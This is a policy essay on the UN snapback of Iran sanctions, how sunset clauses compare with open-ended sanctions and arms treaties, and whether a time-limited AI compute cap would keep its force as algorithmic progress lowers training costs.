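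Other governments thought the ordinary meaning of "participant" settled the matter. Indonesia argued in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* (2020) that the United States had withdrawn, so the American letter was not a notification under paragraph 11. A group of international lawyers reached the same conclusion in a note published by Völkerrechtsblog (2020), finding no support for the American reading in the text, its context or what the remaining parties had done since 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Washington had announced its departure with words such as "ceased" and "terminated".

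A court that looked only at the list in paragraph 10 might have accepted the American argument. But under that argument, a state could give up all its duties under the deal and still enforce it, and the United States could punish Iran for breaches that began a year after the United States left. It is hard to believe that Russia, China or Iran agreed to that in 2015.

Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to the president to reject the claim. *13 of 15 UNSC Members Reject US Snapback Attempt*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, lists them. Apart from the United States, only the Dominican Republic is missing, the one member that had backed the American draft a week earlier. On 25 August Indonesia's ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, who held the presidency that month, said he was "not in the position to take further action". His successor from Niger kept to that decision in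 September. The new president added that any member, including the United States, was free to propose the resolution on keeping the sanctions lifted, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020). Pompeo promised to veto any such resolution.

The Council did not vote, and the two sides disagreed about what that meant. Under paragraph 12, the old sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" a resolution, so the United States held that they were back in force, and Pompeo announced this thirty days after his letter. Other states held that the thirty-day period had never started. The E3 called the notification "incapable of having legal effect", and the UN Secretary-General left the question to the Council. The American Society of International Law's *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback* records that other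 states "broadly ignored" Pompeo's announcement.

The 2015 drafters designed snapback so that a veto could not block it, but they did not appoint anyone to decide whether a notification was valid. This gap hurt the United States in 2020, and Russia and China used it in 2025.

### The European decision in 2025

The E3 had never left the deal, so they could still use snapback. They held it in reserve while Iran raised its enrichment from 3.67 to 60 per cent, and did not decide to use it until the last summer before it was due to expire.

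The loss of inspections was one of two things that forced the decision. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, its inspection duties under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Israel then attacked Iran, starting a twelve-day war in which American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Before the strikes Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and afterwards nobody outside Iran could verify where it was.

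The other was timing, because a notification needed thirty days to take effect and the E3 had to send one by about the middle of September or lose the power for good. They also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, according to Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

The E3 first offered Iran a delay. They would support a temporary extension of Resolution 2231 if Iran let the IAEA back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August but did not reach an agreement. Iran readmitted inspectors to its working power reactor at Bushehr, but this was not enough for the E3. The reactor was not one of the damaged sites, as Davenport explained in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (2025).

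On 28 August the three governments each notified the Council. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the limit, thousands of advanced centrifuges, and the rollback of monitoring. They left missiles and drones out of their case, as paragraph 11 required.

The two sides made one real attempt at a compromise during the thirty days. On 9 September in Cairo, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, who had helped negotiate the 2015 deal, agreed with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, on how inspections might resume. Grossi then said the agreement set out clear procedures for inspection, but Araqchi said the two sides would still have to discuss the nature of the access. The agreement contained no deadlines, and the thirty days would run out before anyone could check whether Iran was carrying it out.

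South Korea held the presidency in September and put forward the resolution that paragraph 11 required. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, Britain and the United States voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft got four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Britain's warning that adopting it would have "permanently terminated" the six old resolutions.

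Russia and China then proposed a delay. Their draft, printed in the UN Security Council's *China and Russian Federation* (2025), would "technically extend" the resolution's ten-year term to 18 April 2026. Russia's first version would also have barred the Council from considering any matter related to the resolution during the extension, preventing the E3 from using snapback. Russia and China dropped that clause, but Western governments still opposed the draft, which required nothing of Iran in return for the delay. On 26 September it failed by the same vote, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

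Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that each side blamed the other. Araqchi said that Iran and France had made progress on a plan to extend snapback but that France could not get Washington's approval. The E3 said Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer. Both claims could be partly true, since one of the E3's conditions was talks with the United States, which had bombed Iran three months earlier.

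The thirtieth day was 27 September, and the old resolutions returned at 8 p.m. in New York, which was midnight GMT, so some governments date the restoration to the 27th and others to the 28th. President Masoud Pezeshkian called the restoration illegal and said Iran would stay in the NPT. His government said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement.

The end date on snapback probably made this outcome more likely. Without it, the E3 could have waited to see whether the Cairo agreement led to inspections and acted in the winter if it did not. With it, waiting meant losing snapback unless Russia and China agreed to an extension on terms the E3 could accept. Iran could also hope that the E3 would hesitate for a few more weeks. But Iran had faced the same threat for years without returning to the limits, so a later deadline might only have prolonged the stalemate.

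### Did Resolution 2231 simply end?

Russia, China and Iran claim that the E3's notification was void and, separately, that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions and the Council's role. Iran's ambassador, Amir-Saeid Iravani, told the Council in December 2025 that the resolution had "ceased to have any legal effect or operative mandate", according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

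The second claim depends on the first. If the notification was valid, the old sanctions were already back by 18 October, and paragraph 9 cancelled the planned termination. If it was void, paragraph 8 took effect and ended the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue.

One argument against the notification, which Araqchi made in a letter of 20 July 2025, is that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of their own commitments. They had failed to deliver the promised trade after the American withdrawal, and in October 2023 they had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. A similar argument defeated the United States in 2020, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal, while the E3 had stayed, kept using its procedures and accused Iran of breaking it. If a state could lose its status just by failing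 to meet its commitments, Iran would have lost its own years earlier.

Russia's procedural objection has more substance. The JCPOA has a dispute process of up to 35 days, which Security Council Report describes as the first stage of snapback. The E3 started that process in January 2020 and then suspended it. Russia argued that they had to complete the process before going to the Council. Britain answered that a notification by a participant was "all that is required". The wording of Resolution 2231 supports Britain, because paragraph 11 requires no earlier stage and paragraph 10 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures first.

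The E3 therefore have the better case on the text, though their reading can be disputed. They also had much more support than Pompeo. Thirteen Council members rejected his notification in writing in 2020, while nine voted against keeping the sanctions lifted in 2025. The Secretary-General stayed out of the dispute in 2020, but in 2025 the Secretariat issued a public note that the sanctions applied again, which Russia and China criticised.

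### A committee without a chair

Resolution 1737, one of the restored resolutions, had created a committee of all fifteen Council members to run the sanctions. A panel of experts supported the committee until both stopped work in January 2016. In the E3's view, both existed again from September 2025, but they still needed people to run them.

The Council chooses its committee chairs by agreement among all fifteen members, including Russia and China, which say the Iran sanctions committee does not exist. By August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on any of its committee chairs for the year, the longest such delay in its history, as Massoud reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). The Council's monthly presidents filled in as chairs. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation,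 said that Russia was retaliating for the restoration of the sanctions, with implicit support from China.

Opponents of the sanctions could not stop the Council from discussing them. In March 2026, two weeks into its war with Iran, the United States held the presidency and scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. Russia demanded a vote on whether the subject was on the agenda. Permanent members have no veto over procedural questions, and the United States won by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In June, under Colombia's presidency, Russia forced a similar vote, and 11 members again voted for the agenda.

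But the committee takes decisions by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop it from acting. In June, Colombia drafted a report on the nine months since the restoration. According to Security Council Report, the draft said that the committee had held no meetings, that the United States had proposed changes to the list of sanctioned people and companies, and that the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, had nominated eight experts for the panel. China and Russia apparently opposed both the changes and the nominations, and neither went through. They then objected to the report as well, so the Council held its briefing meeting without a briefer.

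The wars made it harder to find out what Iran was doing. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's declared uranium, meaning it could no longer trace the material from one inspection to the next. Its board called on Iran to account for the stockpile "without delay", and Iran formally withdrew from the Cairo agreement the same day. The war that began in February 2026 further delayed the return of inspectors. A ceasefire in April led to talks on a settlement covering the nuclear programme and sanctions, but by September there was no deal.

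On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaching its nuclear obligations. Kossaify noted in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) that this was the first such referral in twenty years. The previous one led to the first sanctions resolution within a year. This time, two permanent members of the Council denied that Iran's nuclear programme was on its agenda. Massoud reported that they rejected the sanctions committee's legitimacy again the day after the vote.

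Unlike the committee, the panel has a fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Its mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, one year after the restoration, although none of its members had been able to start work. The United States proposed extending it by a year, but Russia and China vetoed the draft on 17 September. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

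Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the proposal "did not have any legal basis". The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. Both explanations are plausible. The two countries have held the same legal position since August 2025, but a working panel would also have investigated them first. Russia used its veto to end the UN's expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

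Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that, after the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel inside the committee and focus on getting a chair and an updated list. Both also need Russian and Chinese consent. Another possibility was a monitoring team run by willing governments, outside the Council's control. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that by 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. The legal dispute remains unresolved in December 2026.

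### Who applies the restored measures

The clearest supporters are the United States, the E3 and their partners. In June 2026 France read out a statement on behalf of itself, Britain, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates, calling on all UN members to implement the sanctions fully (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). The Emirates had not joined the Western-led statement on Iranian missiles in 2023, but Iran had since attacked the Gulf states in the new war.

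A government can easily make a statement, so statements are weak evidence of what its banks and customs officers are doing. The committee had received thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze by June 2026. These are stronger evidence, because nobody would bother to seek an exemption without taking the freeze seriously. The committee raised no objection to any of them. Each time, China and Russia wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound.

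Many other governments have not had to take a public position. Somalia voted with the E3 in September 2025 but abstained in March and September 2026. Pakistan opposed the restoration and has since abstained rather than voting with Russia and China.

The American government accuses Russia of breaking the restored rules. In an editorial that gives Washington's view, VOA accuses Moscow of supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, in violation of the 2010 resolution, and of repeatedly buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, in violation of the 2007 one. Supplying the helicopters would be a plain violation if the resolutions are in force. The missile charge depends on when the purchases took place, which the editorial does not specify. No UN rule prohibited shipments made before the restoration, such as the one Washington reported in September 2024.

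The Western states that apply the restored arms ban already had bans of their own. Russia supplies Iran with arms and China supplies chemicals for its missile fuel, so their compliance would matter more, but neither accepts that anything changed in September 2025. The restored rules probably have more effect in other countries, where banks and shipping companies can cite a UN obligation when they turn down Iranian business. It is unclear how many do so, and the lack of a panel makes it harder to find out.

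### Where the veto survived

Snapback worked as designed. Most of the Council and the UN's own staff consider the sanctions restored, even though two permanent members opposed their return. No other part of the 2015 arrangements could have restored them over that opposition.

The procedure removed the veto from only one of the many decisions that enforcement requires. Russia and China could still refuse to agree on a chair for the committee, approve the experts, renew their mandate or update the list of sanctioned names. The drafters might have avoided some of these obstacles by letting the Secretary-General appoint the panel alone, for as long as the sanctions lasted. In 2015 they had no obvious reason to worry about this, since Russia and China had both voted for the old sanctions and allowed the panel to work.

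A full panel would not have forced anyone to comply either. Its predecessor could investigate and report, but the UN has no customs service or navy, so it relies on the states that control the goods to carry out its rules. A panel could have established whether the Russian helicopters arrived and made a delivery more embarrassing to deny. That might influence a government that cares about its reputation for keeping UN rules, but Russia had already put up with a year of accusations over Iranian drones while it still accepted that Annex B was in force.

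Using snapback also had drawbacks. The E3 could no longer threaten to use it, and European officials had credited that threat with helping to keep Iran from enriching uranium to 90 per cent. Restoring the restrictions also gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to drop the Cairo agreement, although the bombing in June had done more to end inspections than anything the E3 did.

The E3's clearest gain was a place in any later settlement. The old resolutions have no end date, so on the Western view only another Council resolution can lift them. Britain and France can each veto such a resolution, so the United States and Iran cannot lift the UN sanctions by themselves. According to Security Council Report, the best way out is a deal between those two, endorsed by the Council, that lifts the sanctions again in return for nuclear limits. Russia and China would then have to decide whether to vote to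 lift sanctions they say ended in October 2025.

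## Do restrictions without an end date last longer?

Restrictions without an end date usually stay in force longer, but states can still disobey them. The UN sanctions on North Korea date from 2006 and still apply, although Russia has turned against them. However, the mandate of the experts who monitored those sanctions had an end date, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. North Korea's banned coal exports have since recovered, according to a human rights group.

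### What a veto does under each design

What a veto achieves in the Security Council depends on what would have happened if the Council had done nothing.

| Design | If the Council does nothing | Effect of one veto | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | The measure continues | Keeps it alive, by blocking its repeal | Sanctions on North Korea |
| Sunset clause | The measure ends on its date | Lets it die, by blocking an extension | Iran arms embargo, 2020 |
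| Snapback | The old measure returns thirty days after a complaint | Restores it, by blocking a vote to keep it lifted | Sanctions on Iran, 2025 |

In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called a permanent Security Council member's power to block the lifting of an open-ended measure the "reverse veto". Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains that a permanent member with doubts about a proposed sanction may prefer to veto it, because any of the other four could later keep it in place forever. An end date reduces that risk. Comparing how long sanctions last can therefore make open-ended ones look more durable than they are, because the comparison leaves out open-ended proposals that never passed.

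Galbraith calls snapback a "trigger termination", a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The Council had occasionally given such a trigger to the UN Secretary-General. In 1999, for example, it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give a trigger to individual states. Galbraith thought this was worth the risk to get the Iran deal, but advised the Council to make triggers harder to use in most other cases. Caron had proposed a different remedy, letting a large majority of the Council end a measure without any veto.

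### Why the Council turned to time limits

The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war, it tied relief mainly to Iraqi disarmament. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, pointed out that the sanctions could not change until all five permanent members thought Iraq had met the conditions, which each member defined for itself. By then, France and Russia were encouraging Iraq's campaign to end the sanctions. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, had both said that sanctions should stay until Saddam Hussein fell from power, although no Council resolution required that.

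The main sanctions on Iraq lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein. Iraqi civilians suffered badly under them, even after 1996, when the UN began letting Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine.

Critics of open-ended sanctions object to the suffering they cause and to the way a single powerful state can prolong it. They also argue convincingly that a government has little incentive to comply if it expects Washington to veto relief whatever it does. An end date can also weaken that incentive, because the government can wait for the restrictions to expire.

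*A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002) described the Council's new practice as the end of unlimited sanctions. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were then at war. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo ended on time. In March 2001 the Council put a one-year limit on certain sanctions against Liberia and said it would consider Liberia's compliance when deciding whether to extend them. It extended them twice. The Council ended that set of measures in December 2003, according to the UN's list of terminated sanctions, and replaced them with new ones the same day.

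The change did not apply to every subject. Global Observatory's *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014) found that the Council typically set terms of 12 to 18 months for sanctions related to conflicts, but no end date for those related to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. No rule required this difference. Time limits divided a working group in which Council members discussed sanctions reform.

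By that standard, the 2015 limits on Iran were unusual. They arose from a dispute over nuclear weapons, so they would normally have had no end date, and their terms of five and eight years were several times longer than is usual for a sunset clause.

Regular renewal works only while the permanent members broadly agree. According to Ungar's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, the Council imposed sanctions just twice during the Cold War and created eleven new sets in the 1990s, but has since become less willing to use them. In Mali, for example, the Council had sanctioned people since 2017, one year at a time. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes how Western governments and Russia fell out over the Wagner Group, a Russian security company working in Mali. In August 2023 thirteen members voted to renew the sanctions and China abstained, but Russia vetoed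 the renewal, so the sanctions ended.

### The North Korean sanctions and their monitors

Seven months later the Council divided the same way over North Korea. It had first imposed sanctions, with no end date, in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2009 it added a panel of eight experts to investigate violations, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. Unlike the sanctions, the panel needed regular renewal.

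On 28 March 2024 the United States proposed extending the panel for another year. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the proposal, according to the Associated Press (2024). The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

These two votes are about as close to a controlled experiment as the Council is likely to provide. Both proposals had thirteen supporters and met one veto. Mali's sanctions disappeared and North Korea's survived, because only Mali's had an end date. (Mali's government had also asked for an end to its sanctions, but that does not change how the votes count.)

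Russia evidently understood the difference, because during the negotiations it pushed for the North Korean sanctions themselves to come up for a decision every year. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) records that members postponed the vote from 22 March to allow more time for talks, which apparently produced no new text. Washington and its allies lost the panel by refusing Russia's proposal, but agreeing would have let Russia end all the sanctions alone within twelve months, which would have been a far greater loss.

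Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the sanctions had proved "irrelevant" and "detached from reality" in restraining North Korea's nuclear programme. He had a point, since North Korea had tested five more nuclear weapons after the sanctions began. But Russia also wanted the experts gone because it was by then acquiring North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, which the sanctions prohibit. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain accused Russia of trying to silence investigations into its own violations.

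Having no end date also made the sanctions on North Korea very hard to change. China circulated a draft in October 2021 that would have eased them, but it never came to a vote, apparently because too few members supported it. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to tighten them. The Council last added to the sanctions in December 2017, so the current rules predate the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and North Korea's alliance with Russia.

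### What replaced the panel

In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. Two UN resolutions bar North Korean labourers from working abroad, and in September 2026 the team published a report on those who still do. *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), reposted by Mr. Sanctions, accuses North Korea and other countries of systematically evading the ban.

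MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers workers in China, Russia, Africa and other parts of Asia. The team relied on government information from its members and on public sources, and it acknowledges that it could not independently verify everything the media had reported. Before publication, it notified 35 countries so they could respond, and it included the replies that contained substantial new information.

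This is careful work, but the MSMT has less authority than the UN panel had. The panel included experts from Russia and China, so its findings were harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. North Korea called the MSMT a "ghost group" backed by the United States (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*), but it was never likely to welcome any monitor. The bigger problem is that the governments hosting the workers have no UN duty to cooperate with the MSMT.

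The team's members can still act on what they find. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and overseas workers, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). As they have with Iran, Western states are using their own laws to make up for what the Council can no longer do.

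Enforcement still seems to have weakened. In June 2026 the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, and the British research group Data Desk reported that North Korean exports of banned coal and minerals had rebounded. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) summarises their findings, including a shipping network through China and Russia. The timing is consistent with the loss of the panel, but also with the defence treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024. Evasion was already widespread while the panel was working. Its closure probably made evasion worse, but nobody can say by how much, partly because the panel is no longer there to measure it.

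The sanctions on North Korea still have some legal effect. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) shows that the Council's North Korea committee updated one entry on its list of sanctioned names on 13 November 2026. That committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China must have let the change through, though they have blocked changes to the list in the Iran committee. The update is small, but it suggests one practical advantage of having no end date. Russia and China can argue that all the Iran restrictions expired in October 2025, but they have no such date to cite for North Korea.

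Opponents of open-ended sanctions have instead targeted the people who monitor them. When Russia and China vetoed the Iran panel in September 2026, the American deputy ambassador complained that appointments of experts on Yemen and the Central African Republic had also been delayed or refused, the Associated Press reported. A drafter who wants a restriction to last would do well to give its inspectors the same term as the restriction.

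### Why states agree to end dates

The Council can impose sanctions on a country that objects to them, but a treaty needs the consent of every state it binds. End dates are common in treaties. *The Continent of International Law*, by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, examines a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and finds that the typical agreement had a finite term. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements did, and just over half of the environmental ones. This was a surprise, because many scholars of international relations had thought that states make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices.

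*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) attributes this to states not knowing, when they sign an agreement, how events will later divide the benefits. Suppose two countries each expect to gain five units a year from a trade agreement, but a change in prices could give one of them eight and the other two, and neither knows which it will be. If they sign permanently, the loser has to accept two units or break its word. If they sign for ten years, both know they can renegotiate at the end, so both are more willing to sign now.

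A finite term insures countries against a bad bargain, but it also means they have to negotiate again and might fail to agree. Koremenos used a formal model to predict that a finite term becomes more likely as uncertainty grows and as states become more averse to risk, and less likely as renegotiation becomes more burdensome. She reports that the data strongly supported these predictions. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* puts more weight on existing laws and institutions. The two explanations are compatible, since a state may worry less about a bad bargain if an existing institution can correct it.

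The nuclear limits on Iran fit the theory fairly well, since nobody knew in 2015 what Iran would be like in 2030.

The expiry dates for the arms and missile restrictions fit Koremenos's theory badly. In that theory, a finite term works like a trial period, because each side stands to lose something if the agreement lapses and so has a reason to renegotiate. The arms and missile dates had little to do with uncertainty. They were a compromise between governments that wanted the limits and governments that did not, and the negotiators did not plan to bargain again at the end. Iran lost nothing when the arms embargo lapsed, so it only had to wait. The embargo is better described as a phase-out of an older ban, and a phase-out that ends on time has done what at least one side wanted.

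The theory may still explain why the West accepted the expiry dates. Washington wanted protection against an unrestricted nuclear programme, and letting the arms embargo expire was one of the concessions it made in return. But that argument concerns the deal as a whole, and it gives no reason to expect anyone to renew the embargo.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to a treaty limiting their battleships. It set the total tonnages of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each. It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many each navy could build.

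The navies responded by building cruisers, many of them at the 10,000-ton limit. Japan also designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to exploit a rule that carriers under 10,000 tons did not count. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan closed most of these gaps with another treaty in London, which was due to expire at the end of 1936.

This shift into other ships began in the 1920s, while the Washington treaty was in force, because the treaty limited only some ships. A permanent treaty with the same gap would have led to the same shift.

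The Washington treaty did not have a true sunset clause either. It was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and then continue unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end the limits for all five parties. Japan, which wanted equality with the two larger navies, gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

The treaty was therefore set to continue by default in 1936, but it still ended on the earliest possible day. Leaving out an end date does little to make an agreement last if any member can cancel it for everyone and one of them wants to.

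### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Italy, West Germany and others had been reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons permanently, so the negotiators set an initial term of 25 years.

The treaty had an unusual provision for the end of its first twenty-five years. A conference of all the parties would decide by majority, with no state holding a veto, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let it expire at that point.

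In May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. Several non-aligned states had preferred a series of fixed periods, which would have made the nuclear powers earn each renewal. They settled for promises, including stronger reviews every five years, a treaty to ban nuclear tests and efforts towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Permanence reduced these states' leverage, as they had expected. The test ban treaty was ready in 1996 but has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

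The NPT has no end date, but a member can leave at three months' notice if it considers its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its departure in 2003. One state's exit does not end the NPT for the others, whereas Japan's exit from the naval treaty ended it for every member.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two countries could extend it by up to five more. They agreed to the full five years in early 2021, two days before the deadline and two weeks after Joe Biden became president.

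The treaty did not allow a second extension. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for one year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Trump rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. The following week Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

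A promise like that can hold for a while. The first American–Soviet limits on strategic missiles expired in 1977, and both governments kept to them while they negotiated. New START's predecessor lapsed in December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect, and neither side rushed to build more weapons. In both cases, though, the two sides were close to a replacement or at least working on one. In 2026 they also had much less information about each other. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed.

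### When an end date led to renewal

The length of a measure's term explains little about how long the measure lasts. The North Korea panel lasted fifteen years on short, renewed mandates, while Iran's arms embargo expired at the end of its five-year term.

Whenever a measure was renewed, every state able to block renewal preferred it to letting the measure lapse. This was true of the Liberian sanctions in 2002 and 2003, and of New START in 2021, because each side would have lost a limit on the other's missiles. Russia no longer preferred to renew the North Korea panel once it became a customer of North Korea, which the panel was investigating. The Iranian arms embargo never had the support of every state able to block renewal, since Russia and China had wanted it gone in 2015.

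Mutual limits have an advantage over sanctions because a state that lets an arms treaty lapse frees its rival as well as itself, which gives both a reason to renew. Iran's neighbours made no matching promise to limit arms purchases, so Iran had nothing to lose when its limits ended. But the advantage lasts only as long as each side thinks the bargain is fair. Japan in 1934 expected to do better in an unrestricted arms race, or at least preferred one to permanent inferiority.

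The decision procedure also mattered, most clearly for the NPT. Its parties were already scheduled to meet, could decide by majority vote, and could choose only how long to extend the treaty. If each of the five nuclear powers had held a veto, or if the treaty had ended in 1995 unless everyone agreed to extend it, some governments could have demanded far more for their consent. Under Annex B's review procedure, by contrast, Iran itself could block any recommendation to extend the limits.

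These are a few well-known cases, and governments chose the terms of each one for their own reasons. States may prefer open-ended rules where they already agree, in which case those rules would last longer because of the agreement, not because they lack an end date. The votes on Mali and North Korea are the best evidence that the end date itself matters.

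## Would an AI restriction with a set end date keep its force while capabilities advance?

The UN embargo on selling heavy weapons to Iran covered the same types of weapons, such as battle tanks, on its last day in 2020 as on its first. A restriction on AI, by contrast, can lose its force before its end date, because developers keep finding ways to build the same capability with fewer resources. The restriction ends in practice when someone can build what the drafters wanted to prevent without breaking the rule, even if it is still law.

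A cap on the computation used to train AI models would probably stop being effective before its end date. If a government set the cap at a tenth of the computation that a dangerous capability requires, plausible rates of progress would bring that requirement down to the cap in between one and about three years. The arms and missile restrictions on Iran ran for five and eight years. These estimates are very uncertain, though, and a cap might itself slow the research that erodes it.

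### How compute thresholds erode

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Regulators like to count these operations because a developer can estimate the total before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, and because the largest training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can find. A compute threshold is a legal limit or trigger set at some number of operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ operations as a trigger for extra duties. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter regime in which states would prohibit training above a threshold and verify one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

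A current AI chip performs roughly 10¹� operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips almost four months, even at full speed. Better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed for the same result, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress.

The speed of algorithmic progress is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more estimates, all about three or four. Newer work mostly gives higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its headline number on subjective weights for different levels of capability, and the median of the same data is 16. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research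 group that tracks trends in AI, reviews most of this literature. Its best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", largely because outsiders often do not know how much computation a model used.

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations when states sign the rule will need 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The last column of the table shows how long it takes for the capability to become legal to build if the states set their cap at 10²⁵, a tenth of the initial requirement. The rates are illustrative. Two and three are cautious values, and ten is the Epoch AI author's best guess.

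| Yearly factor *g* | Operations needed after five years | Operations needed after eight years | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²² | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁸ | 1 year |

A government could make a cap last longer by setting it lower. At *g* = 3, a cap must start at 1/243 of the dangerous level, or about 4 × 10²³ operations, to hold for five years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 50 times that much to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Such a cap would therefore have banned training models that companies were already selling years ago.

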